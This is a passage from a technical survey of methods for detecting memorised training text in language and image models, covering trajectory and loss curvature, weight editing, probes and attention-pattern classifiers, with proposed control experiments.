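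Even as a prediction, the result has another possible explanation, which is that the low-dimensional texts in the first group were less rare than they appeared. Arnold counted only exact copies, and he notes that near-duplicates account for most memorised content in large corpora. Privacy policies exist in many slightly different versions, so a policy with three exact copies might have thousands of near-duplicates in the Pile, while the description of the lakeside town probably has none. Repetition could therefore explain some or all of the difference. Counting near-duplicates as well would test this.

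### Geometric margin and stored facts

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, come closer to the idea of a stored text that pulls the path towards it. They describe each fact that a model has learned as a basin, a region of hidden-state space into which the model settles when it recalls that fact. Their geometric margin is the distance from the current hidden state $h(x)$ to the centre of the nearest basin:

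$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert$$

The centre $m_i$ is the average final-layer hidden state over several prompts about fact $i$.

A controlled test used 1,600 invented entities with names such as E000123, each assigned a five-digit code. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained to produce the codes using small sets of added weights. Just before the model wrote the first digit, the margin was below 32 for entities it had learned and above 104 for entities it had never seen, for which it invented a code. Across all the test conditions, the margin separated correct answers from invented ones with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for the entropy of the output. An entropy threshold that caught every invented code would also have rejected 99.5% of the correct answers, while a margin threshold that caught them all would have rejected none.

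The result also held for facts the model had learned in its original training. On 196 ordinary factual questions, the margin separated correct from incorrect answers perfectly, while entropy had an AUC of 0.622. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the margin had an AUC of 0.858.

Part of the separation may come from how Liang and colleagues define the centres. The centre for a learned entity is an average over prompts about that entity, so a new prompt about it would probably be close to the centre even if the model had stored nothing. Unseen entities have no centres of their own, and the researchers could check this explanation by computing centres for them too.

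Even if the margin is sound, it can't yet detect memorised passages. It measures a single hidden state as the model starts to recall a short fact. Reciting a page takes hundreds of successive tokens, and this experiment doesn't show the shape of the path between them. The method also needs a list of stored items to compute the centres, which someone searching for unknown memorised text doesn't have.

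The experiment also shows that a basin could mislead, because a path can converge when the model has nothing relevant stored. Liang and colleagues followed the path through all five digits for 60 unseen entities, and 31 of the paths settled into the basin of another entity. The model's predictions were more certain in those cases than when the path wandered, even though it had never learned a code for any of the 60 entities.

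When the prompt gave a different code from the one in memory, the margin for learned entities rose to 102, almost as high as for unseen ones. The nearest basin was still the right one in 96% of these cases, but the margin and related measures had AUCs below 0.75. A memorised passage might be just as hard to recognise after an unusual prompt.

### Image generators

Geometric methods have been much more successful at detecting memorisation in diffusion models, which generate images, than in language models. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step, so its path is a series of increasingly clean images.

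Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, turn the idea of recovery into a definition. A partly cleaned image $x_t$ is in a memorisation basin if no small disturbance to the remaining steps can prevent the model from copying a training image:

$$\mathcal{B}_t(\delta) = \{x_t : \Phi^{u}_{t\to 0}(x_t) \in \mathcal{M} \ \text{for every } u \text{ with all } \lVert u_k \rVert \le \delta\}$$

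Here $\Phi^{u}_{t\to 0}$ runs the remaining steps with a disturbance $u_k$ at each step, $\delta$ is the largest disturbance allowed, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of outputs that count as copies. Once a path enters a basin, disturbances no larger than $\delta$ cannot move it out.

Testing every possible disturbance would be impractical, so Jaziri and colleagues looked for a sign that a path has entered a basin. In models trained on small sets of celebrity photographs, they examined how strongly the output responds to changes in the input along different directions. Partway through generation, the response in one direction grew much stronger than the rest, and then the others rose to match it. This happened on all paths but was more pronounced on those that ended in a copy. Afterwards, the memorised paths became much less sensitive to disturbance, as the recovery hypothesis predicts.

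The researchers then reversed the part of each step that lay along the dominant direction. In models from late in training, this cut the share of copied images from 51.6% to 7.6%. The geometry therefore contributes to copying, at least in these models.

A measurement at a single late point on the path sometimes detected copies better than a score based on the full path. With one standard method of generating images, the single-point measurement had an AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.823 for the full-path score. With another method, the full-path score did better, at 0.912 against 0.870. The full-path score took about 40 seconds per image, while the single-point measurement took less than a tenth of a second.

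The highest scores come from a method that doesn't follow the path. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) compares two directions: the direction in which the model would change an image without a prompt, and the direction of the additional change due to the prompt. The two agree more closely when the prompt leads to a memorised image. The method combines this agreement with the size of the prompt's effect, and calculates both from the same random noise without generating an image.

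On Stable Diffusion v1.4, they tested 500 prompts known to produce copies and 500 others. With one noise sample per prompt, the AUC was 0.994, and the method found 93.5% of the memorised prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. With four samples, these figures rose to 0.999 and 98.4%. Much of this success doesn't depend on the directions, since an earlier method that used only the size of the prompt's effect already reached an AUC of 0.976 with one sample. *Tracking Memorization Geometry throughout the Diffusion Model Generative Process* (Brokman, Gershon and colleagues, 2026) does follow a curvature-like measure during generation. Combining this measure with size improved detection partway through generation by about 5% over the best previous method.

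These results don't carry over directly to language models. A partly cleaned image contains all the information from earlier steps that later steps need, whereas a token's hidden state is only one part of the context. Every point on an image path is also a version of the same picture, so the path has a fixed endpoint, while a path through text moves to a new word at each step and need not converge.

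Disturbances also carry forward differently in image and language models. In an image model, a disturbance to one step changes the input to the next. A language model passes its chosen token to the next step, and a small disturbance often leaves that choice unchanged. If the choice is unchanged, the disturbance remains only in the stored results that attention uses from earlier tokens, and rerunning the model on the text removes it. Text paths can therefore recover from disturbances even when the model has memorised nothing.

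The diffusion experiments also had better labels. Asthana and Belagiannis started with prompts known to produce copies, whereas memTrace's labels show only that a passage was in the training data. The memorised prompts may have been easy to tell apart from the other 500, though, because those came from different sources and could have differed in other ways.

### The missing experiment

Literature searches found no study that measures trajectory curvature on passages a model is known to recite, though one may exist. The detection rate and false positive rate for an unusually straight path are therefore unknown. Until they are measured, straightness is not a usable flag for memorised text, and low curvature alone is not a good reason to suspect that a passage was memorised.

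Curvature is only weakly linked to certainty in ordinary text, but the link might be different in recited passages, which are far more predictable. A straight path can also have causes unrelated to memorisation. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) tracked the hidden states of three models from turn to turn during multi-step tasks. Curvature helped to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones before the attempts had finished, and the failed ones tended to reverse direction.

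*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) is a good starting point for a direct test. The researchers make two copies of a partly trained model that differ as little as possible, one trained on a set of chosen passages and one not. They then prompt with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens from each passage and record the longest section the model reproduces. To test for a distinctive path, an experimenter would run each recited passage through both copies and subtract one path's curvature from the other's. Both copies read the same tokens, so vocabulary, punctuation and length can't explain a difference.

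Tests should also vary how often the passage appears in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that Pythia retains frequent and rare sequences differently during training, so the two may also leave different paths.

Comparing the two copies would show whether memorisation changes the path. It would not show whether the path can identify memorised text in practice, where no second copy is available. For that, the experiment also needs texts that resemble recited passages in other respects:

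| Control text | What it has in common with a recited passage |
|---|---|
| Counting sequences and filled-in templates | The model is nearly certain of every token |
| An unseen passage that the model repeats from its prompt | The model is nearly certain, and the text is ordinary prose |
| Greedy output that matches no training text | The model generated the text itself |
| Training passages that the model fails to complete | The text was in the training data |

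An experimenter can match the two outputs especially closely by pasting the passage into the prompt of the copy that never trained on it and asking that copy to repeat it. The other copy recites the passage from memory, after unrelated text of equal length so that the passage starts at the same position. Both outputs then contain the same words with similar perplexity, and differ mainly in whether the words come from the weights or the prompt. If the two paths are equally straight, straightness reflects how certain the model is, not whether the passage is stored in its weights.

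The experimenter could record the paths as *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) does, by generating the text with greedy decoding and then running the model once more over the prompt and output to collect the hidden states. That paper used the final layer, but a test of curvature should use a middle layer chosen in advance.

With real text it is hard to know how much of a passage's predictability comes from general rules. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, avoid this problem with an invented language of six word categories, each with 10 words. Every sentence uses one word from each category, in one of two possible orders. A model that knows the rules perfectly but remembers no particular sentence needs

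$$\log_2(2 \times 10^6) \approx 20.93 \text{ bits}$$

to encode any valid sentence. If it needs fewer bits for a training sentence, it must have stored something about that sentence. Early in training, the models approached this figure for both training sentences and valid sentences that they had not seen. The largest model later fell below it on the training sentences and did worse on the unseen ones. Measuring curvature at the same checkpoints would show whether the path changes when memorisation begins. The sentences would have to be longer, however, since six tokens give only four angles.

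A separate experiment could test whether the model returns to a memorised passage after being disturbed. The experimenter would shift one hidden state while the model recites, keep the altered results in the memory that attention reads from, and increase the shift until the output departs from the passage. A sensible starting size would be a fifth of a step, which King and colleagues used to shift hidden states. Evidence of a basin would be that recited text withstands larger shifts than text repeated from the prompt.

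Either measure is useful as a flag only if it improves on perplexity, which takes much less computation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* applies this standard to its own predictors and finds that they add information, particularly in larger models and early in training. The number of control passages also matters, because a detector that flags none of 300 non-memorised passages could still have an underlying false positive rate as high as about 1% at 95% confidence.

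## Loss curvature around memorised passages

A model that can recite a passage must have stored something about it in its weights. One test is to change the weights slightly and measure how much worse the model predicts the passage. The usual measure is the loss, the average of $-\log p_i$ over the tokens, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. Loss curvature describes how fast the loss rises as the weights change, and is unrelated to the angles of a trajectory.

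### Narrow and wide minima

Imagine two models that each have a single weight $w$. Training has brought both to the value $w^*$ that gives the lowest loss on some passage:

$$\ell_{\text{narrow}}(w) = 0.1 + 50\,(w-w^*)^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{wide}}(w) = 0.1 + 0.5\,(w-w^*)^2$$

The narrow and wide minima both have a loss of 0.1, or a perplexity of 1.11, so perplexity doesn't distinguish them. They differ in curvature, the second derivative of the loss, which is 100 at the narrow minimum and 1 at the wide one. Moving the weight by 0.1 therefore raises the loss to 0.6 in the narrow minimum but only to 0.105 in the wide one. For a 50-token passage, the model's chance of producing it falls from about 0.7% to one in ten trillion in the narrow minimum, but only to 0.5% in the wide one.

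With many weights, the curvatures form a table called the Hessian. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights $i$ and $j$. Near a minimum, a small change $\delta$ to the weights raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

The entries for pairs of weights matter because a minimum can be narrow in one combination of weights and wide in another. Suppose a model has two weights and all four entries of its Hessian are 50. Moving both weights by 0.1 in the same direction from the minimum raises the loss by 1, but moving them by 0.1 in opposite directions leaves it unchanged. Researchers therefore look for the Hessian's eigenvectors, which are directions in weight space, and the curvature along each one is its eigenvalue. In this example, the eigenvalue is 100 for moving the weights together and 0 for moving them in opposite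 directions.

Memorised text might sit in a narrow minimum because the model relies on a mechanism that works only for those exact tokens, and a small change to the weights would break it. A general rule has to work for many texts, so it should tolerate larger changes. Much of the evidence for this comes from image classifiers, and some of it doesn't concern changes to the weights. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024), for example, studies how the loss responds to changes in the input. Chen and colleagues found a comparable fragility in language models when they added noise to hidden states.

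### Why averaging reverses the picture

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that memorisation depends on the flattest directions in the weights. This appears to conflict with the finding that memorised passages are sharp, but the two results are compatible. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over a large sample of text, and each memorised passage is sharp in a different direction, so those directions look flat on average.

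Suppose that a model trains on 1,000 passages and memorises two of them, A and B. One direction in its weights affects all the passages moderately, while two others each affect only one:

| Direction in the weights | Curvature for A | Curvature for B | Curvature for any other passage | Average over 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all passages | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Used only for A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
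| Used only for B | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.05 |

The loss on passage A curves 25 times as sharply along A's own direction as along the shared direction, whereas the average loss curves only one fortieth as sharply along A's direction as along the shared one. Moving the weights by 0.2 along A's direction raises the loss on A by 1 but the average loss by only 0.001, so someone could destroy the model's memory of A with almost no effect on anything else.

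Averaging over many passages dilutes the curvature along each private direction. Merullo and colleagues describe these directions as largely cancelling in the average, but the quantity they average is never negative, so it cannot cancel. Repeated text is diluted less. If 100 of the 1,000 passages were copies of A, the average curvature along A's direction would be 5, making it the sharpest in the table. A method that searches for memorisation in flat directions could therefore miss the most heavily duplicated text.

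### Estimating curvature and editing the weights

A full Hessian is far too large to compute. A single 4,000 by 11,000 weight matrix has 44 million weights, so its Hessian would have about two million billion entries. Merullo and colleagues instead use K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which other researchers developed to speed up training. K-FAC approximates the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights and equals the average Hessian when the next tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions.

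K-FAC needs two much smaller tables for each matrix:

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad A = E[aa^\top], \quad G = E[gg^\top]$$

Here $a$ is the vector that enters the matrix, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. For the matrix above, $A$ and $G$ together have about 137 million entries. Each pair of eigenvectors, $v_j$ of $A$ and $u_i$ of $G$, gives one component of the weight matrix. The curvature of that component is the product of their eigenvalues, $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$.

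The researchers collected these statistics from about 20 million tokens of OLMo 2's training mixture. They then rewrote each chosen matrix as a sum of its components, ranked the components by curvature, kept enough of the top ones to account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. If $G$ had eigenvalues 3 and 1 and $A$ had 4 and 1, the four components would have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up exactly 60% of the total, so the other three would be set to zero.

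For the 7-billion-weight model, the edit covered two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The edit needs some known examples of memorised text, though not a list of passages to forget. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* acknowledges using a small set of these examples to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

Before editing, Merullo and colleagues checked whether the flat components respond more strongly to memorised text than to other text. At layer 22, the flattest half responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. These are averages over many passages. The researchers don't report how well the response separates individual passages, so its false positive rate as a detector is unknown.

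### How much recitation the edit removes

The researchers tested the edit on two kinds of text that the models could recite. The first was a set of training passages that they had not used to choose the settings. Each passage had a 64-token prefix and a 48-token suffix, though the paper swaps these lengths in one place. The second was a set of historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens.

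They also compared it with BalancedSubnet (BSN), an unlearning method that trains a mask to switch off individual weights, raising the loss on a list of memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. A simpler alternative, singular value decomposition (SVD), splits a weight matrix into components using the weights alone and removes the smallest ones.

| OLMo 2 model and edit | Training passages recited | Quotations completed | Perplexity on other text |
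|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B, BSN | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

BSN works well on passages like those in its list but much less well on the quotations, which were unlike its training passages. K-FAC suppresses both kinds of passage, which supports the idea that memorised passages have something in common in the weights. However, SVD does about as well as K-FAC on the larger model without measuring curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that SVD's components happen to line up with the curvature directions, but did not test this directly. K-FAC clearly outperforms SVD only on the smaller model's quotations.

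The edit suppresses recitation but may not erase what the model stored. When the researchers varied the position of the prompts, the average length of the matching output rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back. The edited 7B model still recited the opening of the United States Constitution. Heavy duplication may explain this, although the model no longer recited the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, which is also widely copied.

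### Losses in arithmetic and factual recall

The edit also damaged abilities that few people would call memorisation. These are some of the 7B model's scores:

| Test | Unedited | K-FAC | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
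| TriviaQA with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

K-FAC suppressed the quotations better than BSN, but it reduced performance on arithmetic and factual recall much more. The model could still answer most questions when the source text was in the prompt, so it had mainly lost access to the facts rather than the ability to read. Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% of its original value for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries.

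In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that such errors occur either because the model may have memorised sums or because it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it rarely needs for other text. If the second explanation is right, low average curvature indicates rare use rather than memorisation, and a detector based on it would also flag arithmetic.

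The gain on Boolean expressions, 12 more correct answers out of 250, is weaker evidence that the edit improves reasoning. In the example the paper presents as an improvement, the edited model groups the terms wrongly and makes a mistake in evaluating one of them, and the two errors happen to lead to the right answer.

### Tests in small models

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, examined the explanation in models small enough for them to calculate each layer's Fisher information exactly. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. After training, they kept only the sharpest directions in one layer at a time. With about 45 directions left in the first layer, the classifier was almost as accurate as before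 on photographs but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose and fell together, so this edit could not separate the two.

In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they calculated the Fisher information from only the correctly labelled photographs, one of the later layers separated memorised labels from general knowledge well. Including the mislabelled ones weakened the separation, and across the whole network it broke down. This is a problem for detection, because someone looking for memorised examples doesn't yet know which ones to leave out. The problem may be smaller for language models, where memorised passages usually make up much less than 10% of the data.

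The results also only partly fit the idea that each memorised example has its own flat direction. The noise images depended mostly on the flat directions, but the mislabelled photographs contributed to sharp and flat directions in the same proportion as the other photographs. Bernstein and colleagues calculated the Fisher information for a single noise image and removed its nine sharpest directions. On average, this reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6% and left accuracy on the training photographs unchanged. The noise images must therefore share some of the directions that store them.

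### Measuring a single passage

Averaging over a large sample describes what memorised passages have in common, but it discards the sharpness that belongs to any one of them. To flag a passage, a researcher has to measure how the loss on that passage responds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MoPe*, did this by adding random noise to all the weights and averaging the rise in loss over several noisy copies of the model:

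$$E_\epsilon\left[\ell_x(\theta+\epsilon) - \ell_x(\theta)\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\sigma$ for the size of the noise, and $\mathrm{Tr}(H_x)$ for the sum of the curvatures for passage $x$ in every direction. The slope of the loss averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point one way as the other, so the weights don't have to be at a minimum of the passage's loss. In the example above, the sum would be 52 for passage A and 2 for an ordinary passage.

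Li and colleagues used 20 noisy copies of each Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights and 10 copies of the larger ones. Their measure detected training passages better than the loss did on the smaller models and about equally well at 6.9 and 12 billion weights. On a small image classifier it did worse than the loss. As with memTrace, the labels recorded only whether each example was in the training data, so how accurately the measure detects memorisation is unknown.

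*Interpreting Complexity*, a post on an online forum, describes a more selective way to disturb the weights. The method adapts a quantity from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which measures how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as the permitted rise in loss gets smaller. A permitted rise of 0.0001 gives $w$ a range of 0.02 if the loss is $w^2$, and 0.2 if it is $w^4$. Losses of $w^4$ and $w^6$ both have zero curvature at the minimum, so the Hessian there is the same for both, but their ranges shrink at different rates.

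To apply this to single passages, the author lets the weights wander for hundreds of steps. Each step adds random noise, moves the weights downhill on a batch of ordinary data and pulls them back towards their trained values $w^*$. The score for a passage is its average rise in loss along the way:

$$\hat{\lambda}(x) = n\beta\left(E_w[\ell_x(w)] - \ell_x(w^*)\right)$$

The constant $n\beta$ sets the scale, and $\beta$ also controls how strongly the steps avoid raising the average loss. The weights therefore move mainly in directions where the average loss is flat, and the loss on a passage with its own private direction should rise most there. The steps can also reveal a sharp rise in loss near the trained weights that the slope and curvature at the starting point would not show.

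On handwritten digits with 10% of the labels wrong, the memorised examples had clearly higher scores than the rest. A simple classifier that used the loss at each step identified them with over 95% accuracy. After GPT-Neo was fine-tuned on simple children's stories and a few planted sequences, the four planted sequences listed scored between 270 and 364, and the seven ordinary ones between 170 and 217.

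The examples are too few and too different from one another to establish that the score detects memorisation, though the gap is promising. Three of the four planted sequences have unusual endings (a repeated word, a string of binary digits and a block of encoded text) and might score highly for that reason alone. The planted sequence closest to ordinary prose had the lowest score. When the author trained on correctly labelled digits, the highest scores went mostly to misshapen ones. The author also notes that simpler checks based on gradients can detect the planted sequences.

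The model may not have memorised them. Their losses before any disturbance ranged from 4.9 to 10.1. If these are averages per token, the lowest corresponds to a perplexity of about 140, far too high for text the model can recite. The post does not give the scale of the loss or report a completion test.

A better test would compare scores for passages that the model has been shown to recite with scores for the control texts suggested earlier for trajectory curvature and for encoded strings that the model never trained on. This takes considerable computation for a large model, because each step involves updating the weights and running the model again on every passage under test. However, the same set of steps can be used for many passages, as can the same set of noisy copies in Li and colleagues' method.

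Merullo and colleagues' edited model could provide a score that takes less compute. Once the edited model exists, a researcher would run each passage once through each model and subtract the original model's loss from the edited model's. The published perplexities imply that the edit raises the 7B model's loss on ordinary text by about 0.18 per token, and the rise should be larger on recited passages. The control texts would need to include arithmetic and rarely mentioned facts, because the edit also worsens the model's performance on those.

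## Classifiers trained on internal states, and what interventions show

Methods based on trajectory curvature and loss curvature start from a theory of what memorised text should look like inside a model. Researchers can also work without such a theory, by training a classifier to distinguish a model's internal states on memorised passages from those on non-memorised ones. memTrace works this way, although it labels passages only by whether they were in the training data. Some of these classifiers reach accuracies close to 100%, but the scores depend heavily on which passages the researchers compared.

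### How to train and test a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. The simplest kind is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{memorised}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring the probe's output close to 1 for passages labelled memorised and close to 0 for the others. The language model does not change. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's output depends only on how far $h$ lies along that direction.

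A probe's accuracy on its own training passages means very little. Even a small model uses several hundred numbers per hidden state, and if there are fewer passages than numbers, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the passages perfectly, even if their labels were assigned at random.

Testing a probe on new examples helps only if they differ enough from the training examples. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found that a probe trained to separate one memorised string from one control was 100% accurate on every model they tried, because it could recognise the tokens. A similar problem arises with a larger collection if the memorised passages are licences and speeches and the others are random web pages. The probe can learn the genre, and it will then pass a test on new licences and web pages. The test passages should therefore differ from the training passages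 in wording and subject, while the memorised and non-memorised passages within the test should resemble each other.

Two further controls are easy to run. One is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, where accuracy reliably above chance points to a flaw in the set-up. The other is a blind baseline, a classifier given only the text, so its accuracy can't be due to the model's memory. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, count a probe as informative only if it beats a blind baseline and falls to chance on shuffled labels.

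### Neuron activations

Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, began with 100 texts that Pythia 1B had memorised, including speeches, Bible passages, licences and song lyrics. He matched each with a similar text that the model had not memorised and labelled 10,000 tokens by hand, half of them memorised. He then compared each neuron's activation, a single number computed inside a layer, between the memorised and non-memorised tokens. One neuron in layer 10 separated the two groups with 99% accuracy on its own.

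Some neurons respond to certainty in general, so Slonski included repetitions, recalled facts and simple patterns among the non-memorised examples. This control is valuable because perplexity doesn't distinguish these texts from recitation.

He next used the most reliable neuron, also in layer 10, to label a much larger collection. He ran the model over 200,000 documents and selected sequences of at least 10 tokens on which this neuron's activation stayed on one side of a threshold. This gave a million tokens labelled memorised and a million labelled non-memorised, and probes trained on them reached 99.9% accuracy. That figure measures agreement with one neuron, because no completion test or corpus search confirmed the labels. A probe on a later layer may also be detecting that neuron's effect on the hidden state.

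Slonski also points out that the memorised runs came from a few genres and the others from any genre. He therefore tested the two-layer version of the probe on a curated set in which both groups came from the same kinds of sources. Accuracy stayed near 100%, which is better evidence than the 99.9%. He doesn't say whether these texts were separate from the 100 he used to find the neuron. This matters because the best of many thousands of neurons will fit the texts used to select it partly by luck.

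Slonski read 1,000 sequences that the probe had flagged as memorised even though their average loss was above 2 (a perplexity above 7.4). About 79% contained a few surprising tokens in otherwise predictable text, typically a website template with a new name filled in, and he counts these as memorised. Another 18% were short formulas such as "Click here to..." and standard disclaimers, which he accepts are not memorised in the usual sense. The probe's false positive rate remains unknown because he read only flagged sequences with unusually high loss.

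The text before a passage also affects its score. When Slonski put five memorised speeches before an unmemorised one, the score for the unmemorised speech's first 20 usable tokens rose from 0.2 to 52 out of 100 at layer 9, although the model's predictions hardly changed. A passage should therefore be tested alone or after neutral text.

The same procedure produced an equally accurate probe for repetition, and together the two probes can distinguish recall from copying, which perplexity can't. When the prompt contained five exact copies of a memorised speech, the model was mostly copying, and the memorisation score at the last layer fell from 98.6 to 40.8 while the repetition score rose from 2.5 to 100. However, a method that finds a near-perfect neuron for two quite different contrasts may find one for many contrasts, including unintended differences between sets of texts.

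### Attention patterns and kinds of memorisation

Slonski's probes treat memorisation as one thing. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides it into three, using passages for which Pythia produces the next 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32:

- **Recitation.** The corpus contains many copies of the passage, as with a software licence.
- **Reconstruction.** The passage follows a template that the model can fill in, such as a counting sequence.
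- **Recollection.** The model reproduces the passage even though it has few copies and follows no recognised template.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether these kinds look different inside the model. For a 64-token passage, each attention head produces a 64-by-64 table of how much weight each token gives to each earlier one. They merged each layer's tables into one and gave the resulting stack to a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of classifier developed for images. A CNN recognises a local pattern wherever it occurs, which helps because a repeated phrase appears as a diagonal line whose position depends on where the phrase is.

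They trained CNNs on 4,000 passages per class and tested them on 2,000, using Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights. For each class they calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of passages assigned to the class that belong there with the share of the class that the CNN finds. They ranked 54 ways of dividing the passages by the lowest F1 score of any class:

| Classes, besides non-memorised | Lowest F1 score |
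|---|---|
| Recite, reconstruct, recollect | 64.7% |
| Best of the other divisions into three | 72.8% |
| Guess, recall | 89.0% |

In the last row, a passage counts as guessed if the model can largely predict its second half from the first, because it follows a template or because at least half of the second half overlaps with the first. Every other passage the model completes counts as recalled. Having fewer classes makes the task easier, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. When the scores are rescaled so that 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect classification, they are about 53%, 64% and 84%.

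Recollection was the class the CNNs most often confused with the others. Dentan and colleagues conclude that recollection is not a separate mechanism and that many apparently rare passages have near-duplicates or follow templates that the definition missed. Arnold's counts of exact copies had the same problem.

Recollected passages do behave differently from recited ones during training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that the loss on recited sequences separated from the loss on control sequences within 256 training steps, and the loss on recollected sequences did so within 1,000, both less than 1% of the way through training. The two findings are compatible, because a widely copied text would appear in training sooner and more often, and the model might still process both kinds in the same way once it has learned them.

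The guess class is useful for detection because guessed passages pass the completion test even though the model probably did not need to train on them. A detector that sets them aside would remove a common source of false positives. However, some of the CNN's 89% score probably comes from the text alone. Any competent model attends to repeated phrases, even in passages it did not train on. Genre could also help the CNN separate recalled passages from non-memorised ones, because most of what Pythia memorises is code or similar material, and line breaks appear as vertical bars in the attention tables. Training the same CNN on tables from a model not trained on the Pile would show how much of the score depends on memorisation.

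### Membership in hidden states and in predictions

Dai and colleagues' probes test for membership rather than recitation. A linear probe on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B reached an AUC of 0.78 at around layer 20 on Wikipedia passages from before and after a cutoff date, well above the blind baseline. The best AUCs were only 0.553 and 0.605 on two sets of text from the later stages of training another model, Tulu 3. The 0.78 may partly reflect when the passages were written, because the baseline used word statistics and a large model's hidden states may carry subtler clues to a text's date.

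A successful probe leaves open whether training changed what the hidden states contain or only how the model turns them into predictions. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues measured how well each layer predicts the next token of the text in two ways:

- **Decodable information, $D$.** They trained a new linear probe to predict the token from the hidden state.
- **Used information, $U$.** They applied the model's own final step to the hidden state, as Chen and colleagues did with middle layers.

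Both scores are reductions in loss compared with a guess based only on how common each token is. If $D$ is larger than $U$, the hidden state contains information that the model's own output step would not yet reveal. To find the effect of membership, the researchers compared how each score changed during training for members and non-members:

$$\mathrm{DiD}[X] = \overline{\Delta X}_{\text{members}} - \overline{\Delta X}_{\text{non-members}}$$

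They trained Tulu 2 7B on some competition mathematics problems (members) and held others back (non-members). Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of chosen texts, raised both scores more for members than for non-members, and the difference grew with repeated passes over the data. They also tried a method that exposes membership by rewarding the model for reconstructing candidate texts. This made the model's predictions worse overall, but less so for members. In one version, $U$ at the final layer ended up higher for members by 0.18 and 0.20 on the two problem sets, with no comparable change in $D$.

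To find where this effect arose, Dai and colleagues copied hidden states between versions of the model from before and after training. The effect arose between layers 8 and 20 on one problem set, but on the other they could establish only that it arose after layer 8. Depending on how a model was trained, membership can therefore appear in what the hidden states contain or mainly in how the model uses them, and a probe that looks for only one of these may miss the other.

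In a further experiment, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on mathematics problems with a reward that depended almost entirely on the final answer and never on the written solution. After this training, the loss on the solutions distinguished problems used in training from other problems no better than guessing (AUC 0.494), whereas two passes of ordinary fine-tuning gave an AUC of 0.908. Yet the reward-trained model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems used in training and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. The size of this gap is very uncertain because each group had only 64 problems.

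### The leave-one-out study

To keep the test passages different from the training passages, Rupa and Andy train a probe on all but one of a set of memorised passages, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until each passage has been the one left out. A probe that succeeds can't be recognising a particular string, so it must be detecting something that the memorised passages share.

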